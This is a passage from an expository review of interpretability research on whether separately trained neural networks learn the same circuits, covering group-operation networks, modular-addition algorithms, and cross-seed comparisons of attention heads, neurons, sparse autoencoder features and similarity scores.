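Chughtai and colleagues then trained the one-hidden-layer network on permutations of five objects with 50 seeds. The sign and standard representations were the most common. The standard-times-sign representation and the two 5-dimensional ones appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the 6-dimensional one never appeared. Networks most often learned two representations, but some learned more.

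The number of frequencies also depended on the architecture. On the clock with 113 hours, the one-hidden-layer networks used 10 to 15 frequencies, while the transformers used only 3 or 4 despite having more weights.

The order in which networks learned representations also varied. On the shuffles of six objects, one run learned the standard representation before 5b, while another learned 5b first. Networks on such tasks often show grokking, in which they memorise the training pairs early and do well on new pairs only much later. In Barez and colleagues' account, the general circuit forms gradually while test performance still looks flat. Circuits that form at different times can produce separate jumps in performance. One shuffle network had two jumps because it formed a standard circuit first and a five-dimensional one later.

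### Simplicity and chance

These networks also test the argument that a bias towards simplicity makes networks converge. When the modulus is prime, no frequency is simpler than another. For example, if a + b = c modulo 113, then 14a + 14b = 14c as well, so relabelling every number n as 14n leaves the addition table unchanged but turns frequency 1 into frequency 14. The task therefore favours neither frequency, and which of the two a network uses can only be due to chance.

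The shuffles are a better test because their representations differ in size. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer low dimensions. They did not expect to find any representation above dimension 4, since that is the lowest dimension at which a representation of these shuffles is faithful. The networks did tend toward low dimensions. The sign consistently came first, and the largest representation never appeared. But many networks learned a five-dimensional representation. The standard representation was also more common than standard times sign, although the latter has the same dimension and performs better for a given total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues concede that dimension may be the wrong measure of simplicity, since a larger representation can sometimes achieve the same loss with smaller weights.

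Later work on clocks explains how the random seed determines each neuron's frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with one hidden layer that add modulo 23. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequencies grow independently at first. Those that start strongest and have the best-aligned input and output waves grow fastest, and one soon dominates the neuron. The starting weights therefore largely determine the outcome, as Chughtai and colleagues had suspected.

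In a network with 512 neurons, all 11 possible frequencies appeared. Two such networks would use the same set of frequencies and differ mainly in which neurons have which frequency, so enough width can remove this difference between seeds. Width may not always be sufficient, since the transformers in Chughtai et al. also had 512 hidden neurons but used only three or four of the 56 frequencies available on a 113-hour clock. The experiments also differ in other ways, including that He et al. used a complete addition table for their main results, while Chughtai et al. withheld part of theirs.

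In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, the same researchers (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to other groups. They proved that for any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, paired with its mirror image if it has one. The proof assumes a squaring function in place of max(0, z), training on complete tables, and an approximation to the loss that holds while the output scores are small.

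In their experiments with wide networks trained on the 24 shuffles of four objects, neurons settled on higher-dimensional representations more often, which goes against the idea that simpler representations win. This happens because larger representations start with an advantage. At random starting weights, a representation of dimension d takes up an average share of d² divided by the number of elements in the group. For five objects, that is 1/120 for the sign representation, 16/120 for the standard representation and 36/120 for the six-dimensional one.

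By this reasoning the six-dimensional representation should be common, but it appeared in none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs. The two results do not directly conflict, because one is a count of neurons and the other is a count of whole networks. Chughtai and colleagues also trained for 250,000 passes with a penalty on large weights, and a circuit with an early advantage may not last through that training. Levine lists as an open problem how to find the probability that training selects each representation, given a group, a width and a weight penalty. An answer would have to explain Chughtai and colleagues' lists of learned representations.

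### A periodic table of circuits

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that their results support weak universality and contradict strong universality. All 56 networks fit one family of circuits, with one member for each irreducible representation, so the general method is the same across seeds, groups and architectures. But networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, contained different members of the family. A researcher who reverse-engineered only the first shuffle network would have found two of the six possible circuits and could have mistaken them for the only solution.

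Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a "periodic table" of features may still be possible, an idea Olah and colleagues had linked to the strongest form of universality. Their table would list every part a network might contain, and each network would combine some of those parts, as a chemical compound combines elements. The table for shuffles of five objects has six entries. Researchers could use such a table to decide what to look for in a new network, but they would still have to examine the network to learn which entries it uses.

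Mathematicians had drawn up the list for group operations long before anyone trained a network on them. No such list exists for recognising photographs or writing text, so researchers would have to compile one by reverse-engineering many networks. Chughtai and colleagues propose starting with the MultiBERTs and checking whether they all contain a circuit for picking the right name to complete a sentence, which other researchers had found in GPT-2. Such a list could easily be incomplete, since even 50 runs on the shuffles turned up only five of the six entries.

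## Disputes over whether those circuits really differ

Chughtai and colleagues counted each irreducible representation as a separate circuit, so two shuffle networks that used different representations had different circuits. Other researchers have since divided the same kind of network into parts differently and gotten different counts. Some networks that differ by Chughtai and colleagues' criterion are alike by another, and vice versa.

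### Neurons that track cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) retrained the same one-hidden-layer network on the shuffles of five and of six objects. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Instead, nearly every neuron responded to the coset that a shuffle belongs to.

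A coset is the set of elements produced by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. A subgroup is a set of elements within a group that forms a group by itself. For example, five cards in slots 1 to 5 can be shuffled in 120 ways. The 24 shuffles that leave the card in slot 1 in place form a subgroup, and doing any two of them in a row also leaves that card in place. Swapping slots 1 and 2 and then doing each of these 24 shuffles gives a coset, which contains the 24 shuffles that bring the card from slot 2 to slot 1. There are five cosets of this kind, one for each slot that the card in slot 1 can come from, and every shuffle belongs to exactly one of them. Doing the swap last gives a different set of cosets, sorted by where the card in slot 1 goes.

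Stander and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a neuron that helps determine whether the card in slot 5 ends up in slot 1. The network has to combine two shuffles, b followed by a. Let j be the slot that b moves the card to, and let k be the slot whose card a moves to slot 1. The card ends up in slot 1 exactly when j = k. The neuron receives one number that depends only on k and another that depends only on j.

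| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from a, if k is this slot | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from b, if j is this slot | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum of the two numbers is

(6 − 2k) + (2j − 6) = 2(j − k)

which is zero exactly when j = k. The neuron outputs max(0, 2(j − k)). If the output is positive, the card certainly does not end up in slot 1, and the output weights lower the scores of the 24 candidates that would put it there. If the output is zero, either j = k or j is smaller than k. A partner neuron with the opposite signs covers the second case, and the two outputs add up to 2|j − k|. There are 25 such questions, one for each starting slot and final slot, and their answers together identify a single shuffle.

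Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups (156 for five objects) for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's values. They divided the variance within cosets by the total variance, so a ratio near zero means the neuron is nearly constant on each coset. In the median five-object network, the ratio was below 0.00001 for 104 of the 128 neurons. Removing the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more, which no subgroup helped to explain, left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and lowered it to 98% or 99% in the other two.

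Stander and colleagues also tested predictions of the coset account by changing the networks. In one test, they replaced max(0, z) with the absolute value of z in every neuron. A neuron would then output 2|j − k| without needing a partner. The average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, although no network had trained with the new function. They argued that Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm does not predict this improvement.

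### One circuit or two

The outputs alone can hardly decide between the two accounts. If a network works by cosets, a candidate's score rises with the number of cosets it shares with the right answer. For the slot cosets, this number is how many cards the candidate and the right answer put in the same place, which is one more than the character of the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues use the match between output scores and characters as part of their evidence for matrix multiplication, but the match would therefore appear under either account.

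The accounts disagree about which networks are the same. Ten of the 120 shuffles correspond to the rotations and reflections of a regular pentagon, and this subgroup has 12 cosets. A neuron that tracks these cosets can have weights that fit either of the two five-dimensional representations, and Stander and colleagues saw both, depending on the run. These are two circuits by Chughtai and colleagues' criterion, but Stander and colleagues treat them as one because the neurons track the same cosets and behave identically. Some of the variation between seeds in the earlier lists of representations may therefore come from how the circuits were labeled.

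The coset criterion also reveals differences that the representation criterion misses. The group of 120 shuffles has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so two networks can use the same representation while tracking different cosets. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had some neurons for the sign and some for the slot cosets. Many also had neurons for other subgroups, sometimes only one or two per subgroup, and the mixture varied with the seed.

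### Matrices that rearrange corners

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that accounts for both observations. The shuffles of four objects have a representation by 3 × 3 matrices, each of which turns or reflects a tetrahedron onto itself, rearranging its four corners. For five objects, the standard representation does the same to a five-cornered figure in four dimensions. The shuffles that leave one corner in place form a subgroup, and those that move it to a particular other corner form a coset. A neuron's input weights can therefore be both combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that weights with both properties must come from such a set of corners.

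Their account also specifies how the neurons fit together. In the card example, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are numbers attached to the five corners. The coset account would allow each of the 25 questions its own five numbers, provided they cancel when j = k. In Wu and colleagues' circuit, all 25 use the same five. The score of a candidate c then simplifies, apart from a constant, to a sum over the five cards:

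score(c) = −[max(0, 2(j₁ − k₁)) + … + max(0, 2(j₅ − k₅))]

Here b moves a card to slot j, and a would have to take the card from slot k to put it where c puts it. For the right answer, j equals k for every card and the score is zero. Every other candidate has at least one card with j greater than k, so its score is negative.

The formula gives a simpler explanation of the absolute-value result. The five j's and the five k's are each the numbers 1 to 5 in some order, so the differences j − k add up to zero, and the positive and negative differences have the same total size. Taking absolute values therefore doubles every score, which makes an accurate network more confident. Doubling the scores roughly squares a loss this small, so one would expect the loss to fall very sharply.

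Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so the networks cannot be using coset circuits. All the changes had effects in the same direction. The reported losses are averages over 128 runs for each group.

| Change to the network | Shuffles: accuracy | Shuffles: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
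|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the input weights for a and b | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of a's number only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

A failure on these tests would have counted heavily against the coset account, but passing them is only weak support for it.

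The number of corners also helps to explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than standard times sign, which has the same dimension. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of corners. The smallest figure for the standard representation has five corners, so its circuit needs 25 neurons. Standard times sign needs ten corners and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which the networks never learned, needs 20 corners and 400 neurons, more than the 128 in the network. Wu and colleagues report that ranking the representations by circuit size matches ranking them by how often networks learned them. Circuit size does not predict the rates themselves, since one five-dimensional representation needs only 36 neurons but was about as rare as standard times sign.

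### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test for an explanation, which is to use it to prove that the network is accurate. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. If an explanation is correct, it should provide a shortcut. Their method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
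2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong one in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs on which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

A guarantee based on a wrong explanation may be low, but it is still true. In the idealised corner circuit, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so checking one pair is enough for the second step.

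For 45 of 100 networks trained on the shuffles of five objects, proofs based on the corner account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it takes to run every pair. Proofs based on the coset account alone gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. This does not refute the coset account, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have turned it into a proof too pessimistically.

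Most guarantees from the corner account were close to either 100% or 0%. Of the 100 networks, 45 turned out not to fit the account. In some, the neurons did not all use the same numbers for the corners. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions, so attempting a proof revealed a difference between seeds that neither description would have shown.

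### Clock and Pizza

In modular addition, the disputed difference was between whole algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks with slightly different designs add in two distinct ways. Both ways begin by placing each input on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. Call the two angles α and β. The "Clock" algorithm finds the point at angle α + β, as in the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. The "Pizza" algorithm adds the two points as arrows from the centre, and the result is

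(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The sum of the two arrows lies along a line at half the angle α + β, which identifies the answer, but its length depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a twelve-hour clock with frequency 1, the arrows for 7 and 8 point in nearly the same direction, so their sum is long. The arrows for 1 and 7 point in opposite directions and cancel, so the network needs other frequencies to add 1 and 7. The Clock algorithm does not have this weakness, but it requires multiplication.

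The two designs were versions of one transformer that differed only in attention, the step that mixes information from different inputs. A fixed, uniform mixture was supposed to lead to the Pizza algorithm, and a learned mixture to the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also proposed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance is high if the correct answer's score does not depend on the gap between the inputs. Gradient symmetricity is high if a score responds in the same way to small changes in either input.

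McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its position on a twelve-hour clock. For example, 7 + 8 = 15 leaves 0 when divided by 3, so the answer is 3, 6, 9 or 12. It leaves 3 when divided by 4, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. Only 3 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, and a wave of frequency 3 picks out the second because it peaks at 3, 7 and 11.

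A prime modulus has no such exact lists, but each wave is still high for some candidates and low for others. McCracken and colleagues call a set of candidates around a peak an approximate coset. With a few frequencies chosen at random, the right answer is usually the only candidate near a peak of every wave. They proved that m random frequencies are enough if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

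where n is the modulus. The right answer then leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies suffice. A modulus a hundred times as large needs only nine, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of n.

In experiments with networks of one to four layers, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues could also replace the first-layer neurons with simple fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy in most of the settings they tried. However, their unification depends on a high level of abstraction. They compare their algorithm to a standard search method that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different implementations of the same algorithm.

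### A disc or a torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock and Pizza networks hardly differ in implementation either. They took all the neurons that share a frequency and used the inputs to those neurons as coordinates, so each pair of numbers became a point in space. They then examined the shape formed by all 3,481 pairs modulo 59.

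The shape depends on the neurons' phases, which determine where their waves peak. The input to a typical first-layer neuron is a wave in one number plus a wave in the other. If both waves have the same phase φ, then

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = cos φ × (cos α + cos β) − sin φ × (sin α + sin β)

Every neuron then mixes the same two quantities, the coordinates of the Pizza arrow, and the points form a flat disc. If the two phases are independent, the neurons mix four quantities (cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β), and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the circle that the Clock algorithm requires at this stage.

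Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one frequency in each of two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, a Clock and a Pizza. In each case, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so both networks had formed a disc. A simpler network that adds the two input vectors also formed a disc, which is unavoidable in that design because each neuron applies the same weights to both inputs. A network that receives the two vectors side by side (concatenated) has separate weights for each, and it formed a torus.

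The same pattern held over hundreds of trained networks. The phase distributions of the two attention designs were at least five times closer to each other than either was to the concatenating design's. The two distributions were still statistically distinguishable, and gradient symmetricity differed strongly between the two designs on average, though not in every case. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also carried a wave in the sum a + b, which is closer to the original Clock. The evidence therefore supports a shared geometry in the first layer better than it supports completely identical circuits.

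The torus is a clearer difference, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count it as a variation on one solution because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, much like a shadow. By the paper's topological measures, the two shapes are different, since a torus has holes and a disc has none. The difference also affects the network's scores. Neurons in networks with a disc respond more strongly when the two inputs are close together on the circle, while neurons in networks with a torus respond almost equally to all pairs. The difference in shape comes from the recipe, since the design of the input largely determines it.

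### Which frequencies, and how many

None of these accounts removes the choice of frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues' algorithm begins by picking some at random. Correct answers alone do not determine the frequencies, even in very wide networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, a network with any chosen set of frequencies and random phases adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. The waves do not have to be smooth either, since *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that idealised networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy at infinite width.

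The size of the right answer's lead over the wrong ones gives networks a stronger reason to converge. For a prime modulus p, there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. If a network uses them all equally, the waves add up to (p − 1)/2 at the right answer and −1/2 at every wrong one. For p = 113, the right answer scores 56 and leads by 56.5, or about 1.01 per frequency. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network would give a lead of 2.41, or 0.48 per frequency.

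In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2024), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. If the layer is wide enough, the solution with the largest margin (the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer) for a given size of weights uses every frequency, so two networks that reached it would use the same frequencies. This argument depends on training finding that solution, rather than on averaging over random starting weights as the infinite-width argument does.

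Real networks learn the full list of frequencies only in some designs. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learned all the frequencies when each number had its own input unit. Networks learned only a few when they had a second hidden layer or a trainable table that first turned each number into a vector. This could explain why Chughtai and colleagues' transformers used so few frequencies despite their width. McCracken and colleagues do not know why these additions reduce the number of frequencies.

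The number of neurons that do the work can also vary when the algorithm stays the same. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 with several learning rules. They calculated an effective number of neurons from the sizes a₁ to aₙ of the neurons' outgoing weights:

effective number = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

The effective number of neurons in a layer of n equals n if all the neurons have equal weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. With ordinary training, the effective number in a layer of 256 was about 154. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron, it rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the effective number after ordinary training was only 332, so widening a layer does not guarantee that the network will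 use most of it.

Seeds made little difference to these numbers, but the learning rule had practical consequences. Networks that spread the computation over more neurons were more accurate after random deletions. Those that concentrated it learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had barely used for addition. Damage and further training can therefore reveal differences between networks even after every sum has been tested. Sager and colleagues also checked that their networks were not using the alternative algorithm that Zhong and colleagues had reported, so at least some researchers still treat it as distinct.

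### From toy networks to large ones

For networks trained on small group-theory tasks, researchers can determine exactly whether two networks share a circuit, once they specify what counts as the same circuit. Even so, Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. gave incompatible accounts of the same kind of network.

The share of networks that did not fit Wu and colleagues' account was 45% for the shuffles of five objects, 48% for the shuffles of four and 78% for the even shuffles of five. These shares depend on the task and the training settings even among networks with a single hidden layer, so they can't be used to estimate how often two language models would share a circuit.

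## Comparing the internals of language models

Researchers have no complete list of possible circuits, so they compare language models by looking for matching parts or similar patterns of activation. The resulting scores depend on the models, the tool that extracts the parts, and how much similarity would occur by chance. The most controlled comparisons use models that differ only in their random seed.

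### Attention heads

Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads that work in parallel. For every token in a prompt, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in those proportions. Published accounts of circuits often assign a role to particular heads, and those accounts apply to models from other training runs only if those models have similar heads.

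Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of GPT-2-style models, with 7 million to 124 million weights. They varied the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, the training algorithm, and whether the model had feed-forward layers. The configurations with 2, 4 or 8 layers had 50 runs each, and the two with 12 layers had five each. To measure how stable a head is across seeds, they used the following steps:

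1. Give two runs the same 100 prompts and record each head's attention weights as a table, with one row and one column per token.
2. Compare a head in one run with every head in the same layer of the other run, using the cosine similarity of their tables, averaged over prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 if they have no overlap.
3. Keep the score of the best match.
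4. Average this score over all the other runs.

The tables describe tokens, not neurons, so reordering the heads or rotating the residual stream has no effect on the comparison.

In a model with eight layers of eight attention heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was always a middle one, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so most heads without a good match in the same layer did not have one in another layer either.

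Even unrelated heads score above zero, because the first token can attend only to itself, and this minimum score shrinks as prompts get longer. On a three-token prompt, a head that always attends to the first token and a head that always attends to the current token agree on one row of three, which gives a cosine of 1/3. On a 50-token prompt, the same two heads score 1/50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and the shrinking minimum probably accounts for part of the fall.

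Taking the best match also favors layers whose heads are all alike, because any of them can be a good match. Heads in the middle layers were the least similar to others in their own layer, so they had fewer chances of a good match. Still, a score of 0.70 means that many specialised heads in one run have no close counterpart in another. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, the unstable ones tended to matter more in later layers than in earlier ones, though the correlations were small and noisy.

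The training algorithm had a large effect on how stable the heads were. AdamW is a version of the common algorithm Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). It made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers. The quality of the predictions barely changed, so two training methods can score about equally well and still differ in how much their runs vary.

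Weight decay may help because it limits how many different sets of weights can produce the same output. Two weights that must multiply to 6 can be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, but weight decay favors equal weights because they have the smallest sum of squares. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs arranged the inputs alike by the paper's criteria, however much data they had. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 examples. The effect was weaker in image classifiers, where all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images without weight decay still agreed on which inputs were near each other.

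Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more alike across runs than the heads were. This is plausible because all the heads add to the residual stream, and the same total can be split differently among them in different runs. But they scored the residual stream with a different measure, centered kernel alignment, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

Runs can also have similar overall organisation. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how the prediction of each token responds to small changes in each head's weights, then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar responses close together. Across four seeds of a two-layer model with 3 million weights, the same kinds of token, such as numbers and word endings, tended to appear in the same regions of the map.

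### Individual neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for neurons that respond to the same text in every run. They recorded neuron activations in five runs on 100 million tokens, then matched each neuron in one run to the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. Some correlation will arise by chance among tens of thousands of candidates, so they measured a baseline by repeating the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other runs. They called a neuron universal if its best correlations, averaged over the four runs, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

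In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified as universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Size alone can't explain the difference between these last two models, because they are close in size. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five runs of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three quarters, and most neurons that became universal stayed universal. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal: at the later checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. Nandan and colleagues also report that removing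 all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than removing all the others. This is hard to accept as worded, since the others make up about 94% of the neurons.

These low shares show that individual neurons have different roles in different runs, but the runs may still detect the same features. For example, if one run has a single neuron for French text and another spreads the same information over ten neurons that also respond to other things, no pair of neurons will correlate strongly.

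### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features that are spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on the activations of a language model. It learns a long list of directions e₁ to e_F and approximates each activation vector h as

h ≈ z₁e₁ + … + z_F e_F + constant

where almost all the z values are zero for any one token. Each direction counts as a feature.

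Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on one language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

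All of this variation comes from the autoencoders, because the language model was the same each time. Autoencoders trained separately on two identical copies of Llama 3 8B would share only 30% of their features, so a similar figure for two different models would not be evidence that the models differ.

The share of matched features rose when the autoencoders were trained longer and fell when they had more features. Llama's autoencoders had four times as many features as Pythia's, so the lower figure for Llama does not show that larger models have less stable features. Some of the unmatched features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

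In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unmatched features have in common. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but many features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. Removing these unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder.

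Two autoencoders can learn features that describe the same space but do not match. Suppose one learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, so either can describe any point in the space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any feature in the other, so none would count as shared.

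### The rotation account

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that separately trained models learn the same features but encode them along different axes in the residual stream. To test this, McCann trained an autoencoder on one of nine Pythia-70m runs, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. In most layers the score was below zero. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned another run's activations with those of the first. After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

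The rotations looked completely random. The distance between a rotation matrix R and the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place, satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 trace(R)

where d is the number of dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so its distance from the identity is about √(2d). With 512 dimensions that is 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. This fits the rotation symmetry of the residual stream, which leaves the seed free to determine which way it points.

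There is less evidence that the runs learned the same features. Reconstruction is an easy test to pass. McCann also studied a two-layer network trained on sequences of brackets, where an autoencoder scored 0.976 to 0.990 on the rotated activations of other runs and almost as well, 0.94 to 0.98, on random noise with matching averages and covariances. A better test is whether a feature becomes active on the same tokens in both runs. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation between these activations from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is a clear improvement but still far from a match.

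Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each run and found that their directions matched before any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the axes were randomly rotated, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions would typically be below 0.2. The directions may match because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose raise this problem about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all used the same seed.

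Differences in the orientation of the residual stream or in the features an autoencoder chooses are poor evidence that the models themselves differ. Other differences remain after correcting for these effects. Bali and colleagues compared attention heads using a method unaffected by rotation, and many middle-layer heads still lacked a close counterpart. The weights of McCann's bracket networks stayed far apart even after a search for rotations and reorderings that would align them. The runs gave almost identical outputs, but the effects of removing each component correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between runs.

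The models in these comparisons are all small, with at most a few hundred million weights. The comparisons suggest that depth increases some differences between seeds, but they don't show what happens in highly capable models. Most of the evidence on capability comes from comparing different models of increasing size.

### Measuring similarity with five words

Studies that compare the internals of language models mostly use two kinds of score. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs each model places close together, while centered kernel alignment (CKA) depends on the arrangement of all the inputs.

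| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| car | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| bus | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| rose | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The overlap between two models is the share of each word's k nearest neighbours that they have in common, averaged over the words. With k = 1, models A and B agree on four of the five words, so their overlap is 0.8. Cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and so are car and bus. Only the nearest neighbour of rose changes, from bus in A to dog in B. Models A and C agree only on cat and rose, so their overlap is 0.4.

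To compute CKA, subtract each model's average activation, then take the dot product of the activations for every pair of words. This gives a table K for each model. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

When each word has only one number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two lists. After subtracting the average, A becomes (−4, −3, 0, 1, 6) and B becomes (0, 1, −4, −3, 6). The products add up to 30 and the squares of each list add up to 62, so the CKA between A and B is (30/62)², or 0.23. The CKA between A and C is 0.92, because C keeps the words in the same order and roughly the same places. A is more like B when measured by neighbour overlap, but more like C when measured by CKA.

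Neither score is zero for unrelated models. If we assigned B's numbers to the words at random, both scores would average 0.25. For n inputs, the chance levels are

neighbour overlap: k / (n − 1)

CKA: √(D_A D_B) / (n − 1)

where D is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, chance overlap is about 0.01 for every model. Chance CKA is also about 0.01 if both effective dimensions are 10, but it is 0.49 if both are 500. A larger model can therefore get a higher CKA score just by using more dimensions.

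### Does similarity grow with capability?

Huh and colleagues gave language models 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures, then compared how the two kinds of model arranged these items. For each pair of models, they compared all combinations of layers and reported the highest score. Similarity rose with the capability of the language model. Even at the highest overlap, 0.16, the models shared only 1.6 of ten nearest neighbours on average, although chance would give 0.1 neighbours.

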